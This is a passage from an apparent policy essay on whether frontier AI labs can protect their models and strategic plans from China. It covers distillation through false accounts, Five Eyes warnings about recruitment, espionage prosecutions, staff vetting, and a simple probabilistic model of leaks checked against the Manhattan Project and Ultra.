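The opposing case is that the labs sell these answers to the public. Toner notes that all three leading American labs treated the campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Distillation is also routine. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. Lambert (2026) argues in *The Distillation Panic* that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses this standard technique with the abuse of access, and that the confusion is now shaping bills in Congress.

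Critics also accuse the labs of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text from the internet without asking the people who wrote it. Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab, said Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data "at massive scale". His complaint may be fair, but using false accounts is still dishonest.

American law does not settle whether distillation is economic espionage. The crime requires a trade secret, and an answer that a lab sells to any customer is hardly secret. The best candidate for a trade secret is the model's full reasoning, which labs often hide or summarise and which Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data might count too. Federal law lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to get a trade secret, but it allows reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Distillation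 through false accounts looks like both misrepresentation and reverse engineering. Just Security suggests that a charge of unauthorised computer access might fit better, though it would be hard to enforce against people in China.

The evidence of the Chinese state's role is weaker than much of the public language suggests. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but offered no evidence alongside that judgement. Awareness is also a much weaker charge than direction, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having asked for it. Journalists sometimes blurred the difference. The opening sentence of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) calls the accused "China-backed", while its later summary of Kratsios's memo calls them mostly "China-based".

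Commercial motives are enough to explain what the companies did, because distillation saves them money and they compete with each other as well as with American labs. The Chinese government still benefits and may well approve. The evidence best supports describing the campaigns as commercial copying by deception. Named companies and agencies have attributed the campaigns, but no court has tested their claims.

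The US government has so far threatened more than it has done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft, Egypt Independent reports. By mid-October the government had not put any company on its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to get at Claude's reasoning.

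### What the answers reveal about a lab's plans

Someone who queries a lab's public models learns what those models can do, but learns nothing directly about unreleased ones. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, but until the release it could query only the older models.

A model also doesn't normally contain information about its owner's plans. If a Chinese official asked Claude whether Anthropic was helping to plan an attack on China's data centres, Claude could only guess from its training data or what it could find online. It could reveal a real plan only if Anthropic had trained it on internal documents or given the public version access to them, and a lab can avoid both fairly easily.

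A government could still draw useful conclusions from a released model. If the model is good at breaking into networks, the next one will probably be better, and the government can start protecting its own data centres. But finding this out would take only a few hundred test questions rather than millions, and no lab would notice them. In the sabotage example, where the plan depends on a model that has not finished training, China might learn this way that such an attack was becoming possible, but not whether anyone had decided to carry it out, or when.

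Distillation may reveal more about the company copying a model than about the company that built it. Anthropic watched MiniMax collect training data for an unreleased model and could see which abilities MiniMax wanted most. If the US agencies are right that MiniMax also used Claude for its own programming, it was sending some of its code to an American competitor.

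## Government warnings about recruitment, and the record behind them

Through distillation, a rival can learn only from the answers a lab's public models give. To get anything else, a foreign government often needs a person with access. Western security agencies have warned since 2023 that China is looking for such people on a large scale, and court cases confirm that China has used the methods they describe. It is much less clear how often those methods work, and US prosecutors have often failed to prove that the Chinese state was involved in a theft.

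### What the agencies have warned about

In October 2023 the domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, appeared in public together for the first time. They met technology executives and investors at Stanford University. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called China "the defining threat of this generation".

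They supported this with a few figures and anonymous stories. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through sites such as LinkedIn. Mike Burgess, his Australian counterpart, said his officers had stopped a Chinese plot to place an academic in a leading research institution, but named neither the academic nor the institution. McCallum's figure doesn't show how many approaches succeeded. China would have gained about 20 useful sources in Britain if one approach in a thousand worked, and about 200 if one in a hundred did.

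On 3 June 2026 the same five services published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence, which is separate from the MSS. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes the method. Officers or their helpers pose as a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm based outside China and advertise for foreign-policy or defence analysts. They rank the applicants by likely access to sensitive information, interview them online, and ask for a trial report. They then say the client wants more privileged material and move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report.

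Spies who post job advertisements no longer have to write to their targets first, because applicants send them CVs listing past jobs and security clearances without being asked. According to ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel*, the sites used for these advertisements include LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork.

The agencies published little evidence with the warning. Neither the Canadian announcement (CSIS, *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used to target*, 2026) nor the New Zealand bulletin (NZSIS, *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*) names anyone who was recruited this way. The New Zealand service included a case study, but it identifies no person, date or place. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network.

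An older court case supports the agencies' warnings. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to working illegally for Chinese intelligence. He admitted that in 2018 he had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to his Chinese contacts. So the method works well enough to collect names, and it was in use at least eight years before the bulletin.

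American agencies have also warned companies about spies who apply for jobs rather than offer them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies with classified contracts, reported in January that foreign services were exploiting hiring and expert consultations, and were shifting from purely technical attacks to targeting people (DCSA (2026)). Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI official who said Ding had stolen for China's government, told companies in a video that online recruitment has largely replaced the methods of spy films, according to Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, keeps a list of official counterintelligence bulletins that includes three from 2025, on start-ups, universities and the online targeting of government employees. The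 April 2026 bulletin is about "non-traditional collectors", which usually means students, researchers or businesspeople who gather information without being professional spies.

On 30 September 2026, MI5 issued a more specific warning about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it accused of funding research on AI and other subjects for China's state security service. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects (AsiaOne, 2026, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*). China called the claim "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). Many of the academics may not have known whom they were working for, but because MI5 named the institute, universities can at least check who took its money. Two weeks later, MI5's chief told British technology start-ups to expect foreign spies to target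 them (Koopman, 2026, *'Expect to be spied on'*).

### How Yanjun Xu recruited an engineer

The best account of how an MSS officer recruits someone comes from the trial of Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in the ministry's branch in Jiangsu province. From about 2013, Xu sought technology from Western aviation companies, including GE Aviation, which made jet-engine fan blades from a composite material that no competitor had managed to copy.

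In March 2017 an official at a university in Nanjing contacted a Chinese-born GE engineer through LinkedIn and invited him to give a technical talk, with his travel paid. He gave the talk in June, and his hosts introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association. Nothing up to that point would have looked strange to someone used to academic conferences.

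The FBI learned of the trip and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. From January 2018 he answered Xu under its direction. Xu first asked for information about design processes, and received a two-page document that GE had approved. In February he sent more detailed questions about the blades and their casing. He then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and received one that the FBI and GE had edited. They agreed to meet in Europe, where Xu hoped to copy material from the laptop. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting on 1 April 2018, ten months after the talk.

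In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit both economic espionage and trade-secret theft. A judge sentenced him to 20 years, but the United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Xu's case was much easier to prove than the later one against Ding. Xu was an intelligence officer, so the jury had little reason to doubt whom he meant to benefit, and prosecutors did not need to show that he had obtained a real secret. He had also carelessly backed up his phone to an online account that investigators could search with a warrant.

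German prosecutors recently alleged that a married couple used a similar approach, posing as interpreters and car-industry employees to cultivate professors of AI, computer science and aerospace (Martin and Heijmans, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*). Some of the professors travelled to China to give paid lectures they believed were for civilians, but the audience came from state arms companies. No court has yet tested these claims.

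A speaker can reveal more when answering questions after a talk than in the talk itself. Someone who works on policy at an AI lab would probably refuse to email the lab's plans to a stranger, but might well answer a polite question about whether the lab expects its next model to interest the armed forces.

### Talent programmes

China also recruits foreign-trained scientists openly. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered salaries, research money and housing to people who would work in China full time or for part of the year. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the plan had attracted more than 7,000 people by 2017, compared with an original target of 2,000. China stopped publicising it after American investigators began looking into it. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was recruiting chip specialists, among others, with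 signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000).

Joining such a programme is usually legal, and most countries try to attract scientists. Problems arise when someone keeps an American job and hides the Chinese one, or takes the American employer's documents with them. The Senate investigators found contracts that required members to give Chinese institutions rights to their inventions. But if a programme persuades an engineer to move permanently to China, it gains everything the engineer remembers, without anyone breaking the law.

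The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber is the best-known American prosecuted over a Chinese talent programme. His contract with a university in Wuhan offered up to $50,000 a month. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators about it and of tax offences, but prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets. In 2025 he took a full-time post in Shenzhen.

### The duty to assist Chinese intelligence

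The warnings often rest on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. On the broadest reading, any Chinese citizen at an American lab must spy if asked. The House committee on China adopted this reading in the Nvidia inquiry.

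Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, commissioned a legal opinion in 2018 that found nothing in Chinese law requiring it to plant spying tools in its equipment. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and its explicit penalties are for obstructing intelligence work, which may or may not include declining to help. It does not clearly state whether the duty applies to citizens abroad.

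Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers in 2019 that the law's wording mattered little, because a Chinese company could hardly go to court to resist the security services. Jeremy Daum of Yale thinks critics exaggerate what the law says, but he reaches a similar conclusion in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. If they are right, the ministry could pressure people before the law passed in 2017 and could still do so if China repealed it.

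Having family in China probably puts more pressure on people than the legal duty to cooperate does. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) describes two men arrested in the United States over an effort to find sources in the US Navy, who said they had not been free to refuse China's Ministry of State Security. People under arrest have an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is quite plausible. Still, the legal duty covers about 1.4 billion people, so it is almost no evidence about any one of them. In *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, the country's security service, NZSIS, advises businesses to be "conscious and deliberate" about the information and control they put at risk, but does not tell them to avoid Chinese partners.

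### How the prosecutions turned out

The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritize cases of Chinese economic espionage. That same day, it announced the charges against Fujian Jinhua, the state-owned memory-chip maker that a judge later acquitted.

In 2021, three journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled a database of the initiative's cases. Only 19 of the 77 they found included a charge of trade-secret theft or economic espionage. Many of the others concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or posts. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that figure is hard to interpret because many were abroad and others were awaiting trial.

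Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee, in 2021, after an FBI agent admitted at trial that he had used false information about Hu. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist in Kansas. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

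The case against Pangang, a state-owned steel group accused of stealing DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, began before the initiative and continued after it ended. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had wanted DuPont's method since the early 1990s and had enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California. Liew recruited DuPont employees and signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. He was convicted in 2014 and sentenced to 15 years.

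The companies were harder to bring to trial. They spent years disputing whether the government had properly served them with a summons, then argued twice in the appeals court that they had a foreign state's immunity. They lost both times, and their trial started on 7 July 2026. On 13 July the Justice Department dropped the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. It gave no reason. The age of the evidence may have weakened the case, or the government may have wanted better relations with Beijing, but nothing public confirms either explanation. Sidley notes that this was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the economic espionage law.

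Prosecutors have convicted a spy, Xu, and a middleman, Liew. They lost against Jinhua and gave up against Pangang. A jury found that Ding had meant to help China, but a judge overturned that verdict. Prosecutors do well when they can show a jury the person who collected the secrets, and badly when they have to prove what a company in China knew or whether a thief meant to help a government. The warnings may still be right, since an agency can know more than it is willing to reveal in court. But the cases give a lab more reason to believe that Chinese intelligence recruits people than that it is behind any particular theft.

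MI5 said it ran seven times as many China-related investigations in 2022 as in 2018, according to Martin and Heijmans. In the United States, figures released by Senator Mark Warner in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of FBI agents working on immigration enforcement. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that counterintelligence had fallen far behind because counterterrorism had drawn resources away. The FBI denies that its counterintelligence work is short of staff. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) also reports that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one it had set up for quantum technology.

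Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, OpenAI hired 22 and Nvidia hired 16, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Experienced people are scarce, so some of this hiring may leave the government short of them. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, the law professors Deeks and Eichensehr argue that Congress should find out whether other important companies are at risk without knowing it.

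### Suspicion of Chinese-born staff

Some of these mistakes have harmed Chinese-born scientists. Hu lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before his acquittal. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese-American academics, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. An advocacy group helped run the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Even half those figures would be serious for AI research, which depends heavily on Chinese talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

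Driving such people away can help the rival directly. The United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist, and in 1955 let him leave for China. He later led its missile programme.

Broad suspicion is also an inefficient way to find spies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees with family in China and five work for a foreign service, the rate Dean assumed for a leading lab's privileged staff. A check that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. The lab could investigate everyone flagged discreetly, but if it dismissed them all, it would lose about 50 loyal employees and still have a spy.

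People who want stricter vetting reply that Chinese intelligence itself selects people by origin. Xu's office had a student in Chicago, Ji Chaoqun, collect background reports on eight possible recruits, and all eight were naturalised citizens born in China or Taiwan. Governments already examine debts and foreign relatives before giving anyone a security clearance, and a lab's secrets may now matter as much as many classified ones. Some members of Congress think ending the China Initiative was a mistake. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to revive it under another name, but the bill did not become law.

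The reply supports vetting people who hold important secrets, but it is a poor argument for treating Chinese birth as the test. The ASML engineer was Russian, the accused Google engineers are Iranian, and Yeo's advertisements mostly attracted American officials. Ma reports that the Justice Department also alleges that the OpenAI engineer arrested over a hidden recording device was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. A lab that worried only about China would have missed all of them. It would also lose its best source of warnings, because the MSS is most likely to approach Chinese-born employees, and they will report an approach only if they expect the lab to thank them. The FBI probably would not have caught Xu without the GE engineer's help.

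AI can also vet people badly. The Pentagon plans to use it to check the Chinese ties of professors it funds, after a watchdog criticised its lack of staff. Experts quoted in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) warn that the software may misunderstand research partnerships and so hide real espionage unless a person makes the final decision. Kyzer (2026) argues in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that federal agencies should recognise the danger without making it harder to recruit the people they need. For an AI lab, that probably means checking everyone who joins a sensitive project, wherever they were born, and leaving most other staff alone.

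### China's precautions and American spying on Huawei

The Chinese government has similar worries about foreign spies. Since 2023 the Ministry of State Security has run a public social-media account that warns citizens about foreign spies who pose as recruiters, consultants or friends. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. They feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage. They believed Washington had done this in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at the United States' request. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and brief officials when they came back.

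DeepSeek's parent company went further and held the passports of some of its research staff, according to a March 2025 report in The Information. An American lab could not lawfully do this. The restriction makes it much harder to invite an engineer abroad to give a talk, but it also keeps Chinese scientists away from conferences they would learn from. It also can't stop someone from answering an online advertisement.

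These fears are reasonable. In May 2025 the CIA released two videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to make contact. American spying on a Chinese technology company is also much better documented than most Chinese operations against American ones, because the evidence comes from the spies' own files. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel published details of an operation called Shotgiant, from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had broken into Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied source code for some of the company's products. It wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army, and how to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them.

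The White House said the United States did not pass such intelligence to American companies to help them compete. That differs from what prosecutors accused Pangang of, but the NSA still had Huawei's secrets. It had also obtained a large archive of employees' email, including messages from the chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, and the chairwoman, Sun Yafang. It could therefore learn what Huawei's leaders were planning as well as how the company's products worked. By one internal account, it had collected more data than it knew what to do with. The operation was several years old when newspapers revealed it, and it became public only because an NSA insider leaked it.

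## Could a lab's strategic intentions stay secret from a rival state?

The NSA copied the emails of Huawei's leaders, so at least one intelligence service has been able to read a foreign technology company's plans. No public case shows a foreign state learning the plans of a frontier AI lab. The labs may have kept their plans secret, or spies may have gone undetected. The best way to judge the risk is therefore to work out how knowledge of a lab's plans would spread, and to compare those plans with older secrets of similar importance.

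### Why a plan might leak

If a US lab and its government planned to disable China's data centres, only a few leaders would know at first, but the dozens of people who had to prepare the plan would soon know too. A rival could then find out in several ways. In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions. The hacking group TA419 tried to break into outside policy experts' email, and anonymous officials suspect that China's Ministry of State Security had a source close to Nvidia's chief executive.

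*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes him in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. No public case confirms either claim. Even if both are right, a spy who downloads a lab's code every night could still miss a plan that a few people have discussed only in person.

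### Why it might not

A small group can keep a plan in their heads and off the lab's network, and carry it out before a rival notices. More people need to know a lab's research secrets, but Aschenbrenner thinks labs could protect those too. In his view, only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them closely.

His example is trading firms that use mathematical models to buy and sell shares. People have told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their advantage. This is encouraging, because a lab's plan is also easy to pass on in conversation. But trading firms mostly defend themselves against other companies, which have to worry about lawsuits. They probably don't face a foreign intelligence service that can tap phones or threaten someone's family.

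Leaders can also hide the purpose of the work from staff. An engineer could improve a model's ability to find flaws in data-centre software while believing the aim was to protect American data centres. Fewer people would then know the plan, although clever engineers who follow the news might guess it.

### A simple model of leaks

How likely a plan is to leak depends on how many people know it, how long it has to stay secret and how secure the computers are. Suppose that N people know the plan, that each leaks it to the rival at a yearly rate p, and that hackers find it at a yearly rate q. The chance that it stays secret for t years is

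exp(−(Np + q)t)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Np + q is the number of leaks to expect in a year. If 20 people know the plan, p is 0.5% and there are no hackers, one should expect 0.1 leaks a year, or 0.2 over two years. The chance of no leak at all is then exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

The table gives the chance of keeping the secret when p is 0.5%. "With hackers" means q is 0.3, or roughly one successful intrusion every three years.

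| People who know | Two years, no hackers | Two years, with hackers | One month, no hackers | One month, with hackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 45% | 99% | 97% |
| 200 | 14% | 7% | 92% | 90% |

These inputs are illustrative. The 0.5% comes from Dean's guess at the share of a leading lab's privileged staff who were leaking to the other side, and nobody has measured q. But the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers. Telling 20 people instead of 200 helps a lab a great deal if there are no hackers, but much less if there are. If only one person knew the plan and kept it on the same insecure network, the chance of it staying secret for two years would be 54%, up from 45% with 20 people.

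The one-month figures assume that no spy or hacker is inside the lab when the plan begins, so they may understate the risk. Hackers stayed inside NXP for about 27 months, and hackers already reading executives' email at a lab could learn of a plan the day it begins. Similarly, if 0.5% of staff already work for the rival, a group of 200 has about a 37% chance of including none of them, however quickly the lab acts. For a group of 20, the chance is about 90%.

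### Where the model comes from and what critics say

The formula adapts one that Grimes (2016) used in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes considered only leaks by insiders, so the term for hackers is an addition.

He estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA surveillance programme PRISM, the FBI's use of faulty forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His estimates range from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% a year. The 0.5% in the table is about 20 times his highest estimate. At his highest estimate, 200 people would have a 91% chance of keeping a secret for two years if there were no hackers.

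However, Grimes estimated how often people expose a secret to the public. Someone who would never call a journalist might still take money from a foreign service, or talk too freely to a friend who works for one. So p could well be higher for a lab that a determined state is targeting.

Grimes's own version of the formula gives 28% for 200 people over two years, instead of 14%. It limits expected leaks to one a year, however many people know. That limit is hard to justify for a large group, since doubling the number of people who might talk should roughly double the expected leaks.

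Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises several objections to how Grimes chose his numbers. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which probably makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. But he also counted everyone in an institution as if they knew, which has the opposite effect. He assumed all 30,000 NSA employees could have exposed PRISM. If only 300 of them knew about it, his estimate of p for that case would be about 100 times too low.

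Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect data, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. A foreign intelligence service might need less proof than the public, because it can take precautions on suspicion alone. But it also hears many false stories, so a single unsupported report may not convince it.

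Hagen also points out, more helpfully for a lab, that many secrets need to last only until the people keeping them have done what they wanted. For example, a lab that plans to disable data centres in March does not care much if the plan comes out in April.

The number of people who know a plan also changes as it develops. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extends the model to allow for this. Suppose ten people know a plan for the first 18 months and 200 know it for the last six. With p at 0.5% and no hackers, the plan has a 56% chance of staying secret for the full two years. If all 200 had known from the beginning, the chance would be 14%. A lab can therefore greatly improve its chance of keeping a plan secret by telling most people late, although lawyers and engineers who hear of it late have less time to point out its flaws.

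### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious comparison for a secret AI project. At its peak it employed well over 100,000 people, but most of them did not know what they were making. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, still learned a great deal about it, though Germany and Japan apparently learned nothing important.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began spying for Moscow in 1941 while working on Britain's bomb project. He later joined Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb and said a test was due in July. American codebreakers identified him only in 1949, about eight years after he started spying.

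Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, was about 19 when he offered to spy for the Soviets in 1944. He feared what might happen if only the United States had the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, and the public did not learn of his spying until the 1990s.

Motives like Hall's are a serious problem for anyone secretly planning to shift the balance of power. Security staff can look for debts or suspicious foreign contacts, but Hall didn't need money, and nobody had to recruit him. An engineer who thought an attack on China's data centres might start a war could warn China for a similar reason. The plan itself would give staff a motive to leak it, and a more drastic plan would give them a stronger one.

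The project also leaked without a spy. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through recent American physics journals in a library and noticed that the leading scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Flerov was not the only source, since Soviet intelligence already had reports of the British work.

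The same silence may have helped the United States against Germany. According to Aschenbrenner, Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work. Without Fermi's result to check against, the Germans turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their project. His account is probably too simple, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement, and the German army still chose heavy water.

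Flerov could draw a conclusion from the journals because fission researchers had published freely before they stopped. The leading AI labs already keep most of their advances secret, so one more unpublished result would hardly stand out. A sudden change in behaviour would be more revealing. For example, a careful reader in Beijing might wonder why a lab that regularly reports how well its models can hack stopped doing so just before a new release.

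Moscow may not have learned everything that mattered, even with Fuchs and Hall spying at Los Alamos. Stalin already knew about the bomb when President Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, but there is little sign that he knew the United States would drop it on Hiroshima on 6 August. The spies worked in the laboratory, and other people chose the targets and dates. An AI lab could similarly separate its researchers from its strategic decisions, unless the researchers' own work revealed the plan.

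### Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, including many that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machines. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, by early 1945. Germany investigated the security of its codes several times and wrongly concluded that they were safe. The British public did not hear the full story until 1974.

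Britain took great care to hide the source of its intelligence. Before attacking a convoy whose route it knew from decoded messages, it would often send a reconnaissance aircraft over the ships so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found them. A lab would need similar care, because a precaution such as cancelling a trip to China could reveal its plans.

But Ultra did not stay secret from Moscow. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence, including some about German preparations for the Battle of Kursk. He admitted his spying to British investigators only in 1964. The Soviet Union succeeded where Germany failed partly because some educated people in Britain sympathised with communism, while very few at Bletchley Park wanted Germany to win.

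So p can vary for the same group of people, depending on which rival wants the secret and what the secret is. A lab employee who would never help the Chinese government steal software might still want to prevent an attack on China.

The two projects also give a rough check on the 0.5%. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. If about 2,000 people worked in the laboratory for two years, that is one spy for every 1,000 person-years, or 0.1% a year. Bletchley Park had one confirmed Soviet spy in perhaps 20,000 person-years, or 0.005% a year. Before allowing for hackers, 200 people would have a 67% chance of keeping a secret for two years at the Los Alamos rate and a 98% chance at the Bletchley rate. Both rates leave out undiscovered spies. They also include many staff who knew too little to give much away, so the rates among people who knew the whole secret may have been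 higher.

These estimates make 0.5% look pessimistic, at least for a project with wartime discipline. An AI lab lacks that discipline. Its staff can quit and join a competitor, and hackers on another continent can reach the computers that hold much of their work, whereas spies in the 1940s had to smuggle papers out or copy them by hand. On this evidence, a lab with a secure network could probably keep a plan secret among 20 people for a few months, but it would be unwise to count on keeping one secret among 200 people for two years.

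### Obtaining a plan and believing it

A rival that obtains a plan still has to decide whether it is real. In the first half of 1941, the British government and Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo warned Stalin that Germany was going to invade, but he did not believe them. Five days before the invasion, he dismissed a report from a source in the German air ministry in an obscene note calling the source a "disinformer". When Germany attacked on 22 June, the Soviet forces were badly unprepared.

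Stalin had some reasons to doubt the warnings. He thought Hitler would want to defeat Britain before starting another war, and he suspected that Britain was trying to drag him into the fighting. Germany spread stories to explain why its troops were gathering near the border. Hitler had also planned to invade in May but postponed the invasion, so some earlier warnings that were accurate when Stalin received them looked false once the date had passed.

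Relying on the same kind of disbelief would be risky for a lab. Stalin rejected the warnings because they contradicted what he expected. But according to Dean's forecast, China will already fear that the United States might sabotage its AI projects, so Chinese officials might believe a report of such a plan too easily, even if it were false.

A second source can help show whether stolen information is genuine. Lavrenty Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected that some of the reports about the atomic bomb were disinformation. Soviet scientists could check the physics, and Moscow could compare what the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had sent separately. No experiment can test whether a chief executive means what a memo says, but an intelligence service could compare a stolen memo with the lab's hiring or an official's travel.

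In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that political leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence services paid more attention to the adversary's military capabilities.

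If Chinese officials work the same way, a stolen plan may matter less than expected. The intelligence service might judge an American lab mainly by its chips and by how well its models can break into computers, while a Chinese leader might give more weight to a conversation with the lab's chief executive. Either could conclude without seeing any plan that the lab was preparing an attack, or could see a real plan and dismiss it. The comparison is rough, though, because Yarhi-Milo's cases involve governments rather than companies and date from the 1930s to the 1980s.

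A harmless lab could have the opposite problem, because its rivals may not believe it is harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A lab that has no secret agreement with the US government could therefore have trouble proving it, and keeping its plans secret would make this harder.

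Patell and Guest also argue that knowing a government's real intentions today may not be enough. A government might honestly plan to show restraint but change its mind once it has overwhelming power, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things. A Chinese spy could read every document in an American lab, find no plan to attack anyone, and still be unable to tell Beijing what the lab would do after it built a much stronger model, because the lab's own leaders might not know.

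### Plans that change and plans that labs publish

Anthropic's recent change to its training schedule shows how quickly a stolen plan can go out of date. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A spy who had stolen the earlier schedule would have correctly reported a November start, but the report would have become wrong within a few weeks, like some of the warnings to Stalin.

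The spy could also have waited and read the new schedule, and the reasons for it, on Amodei's website. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

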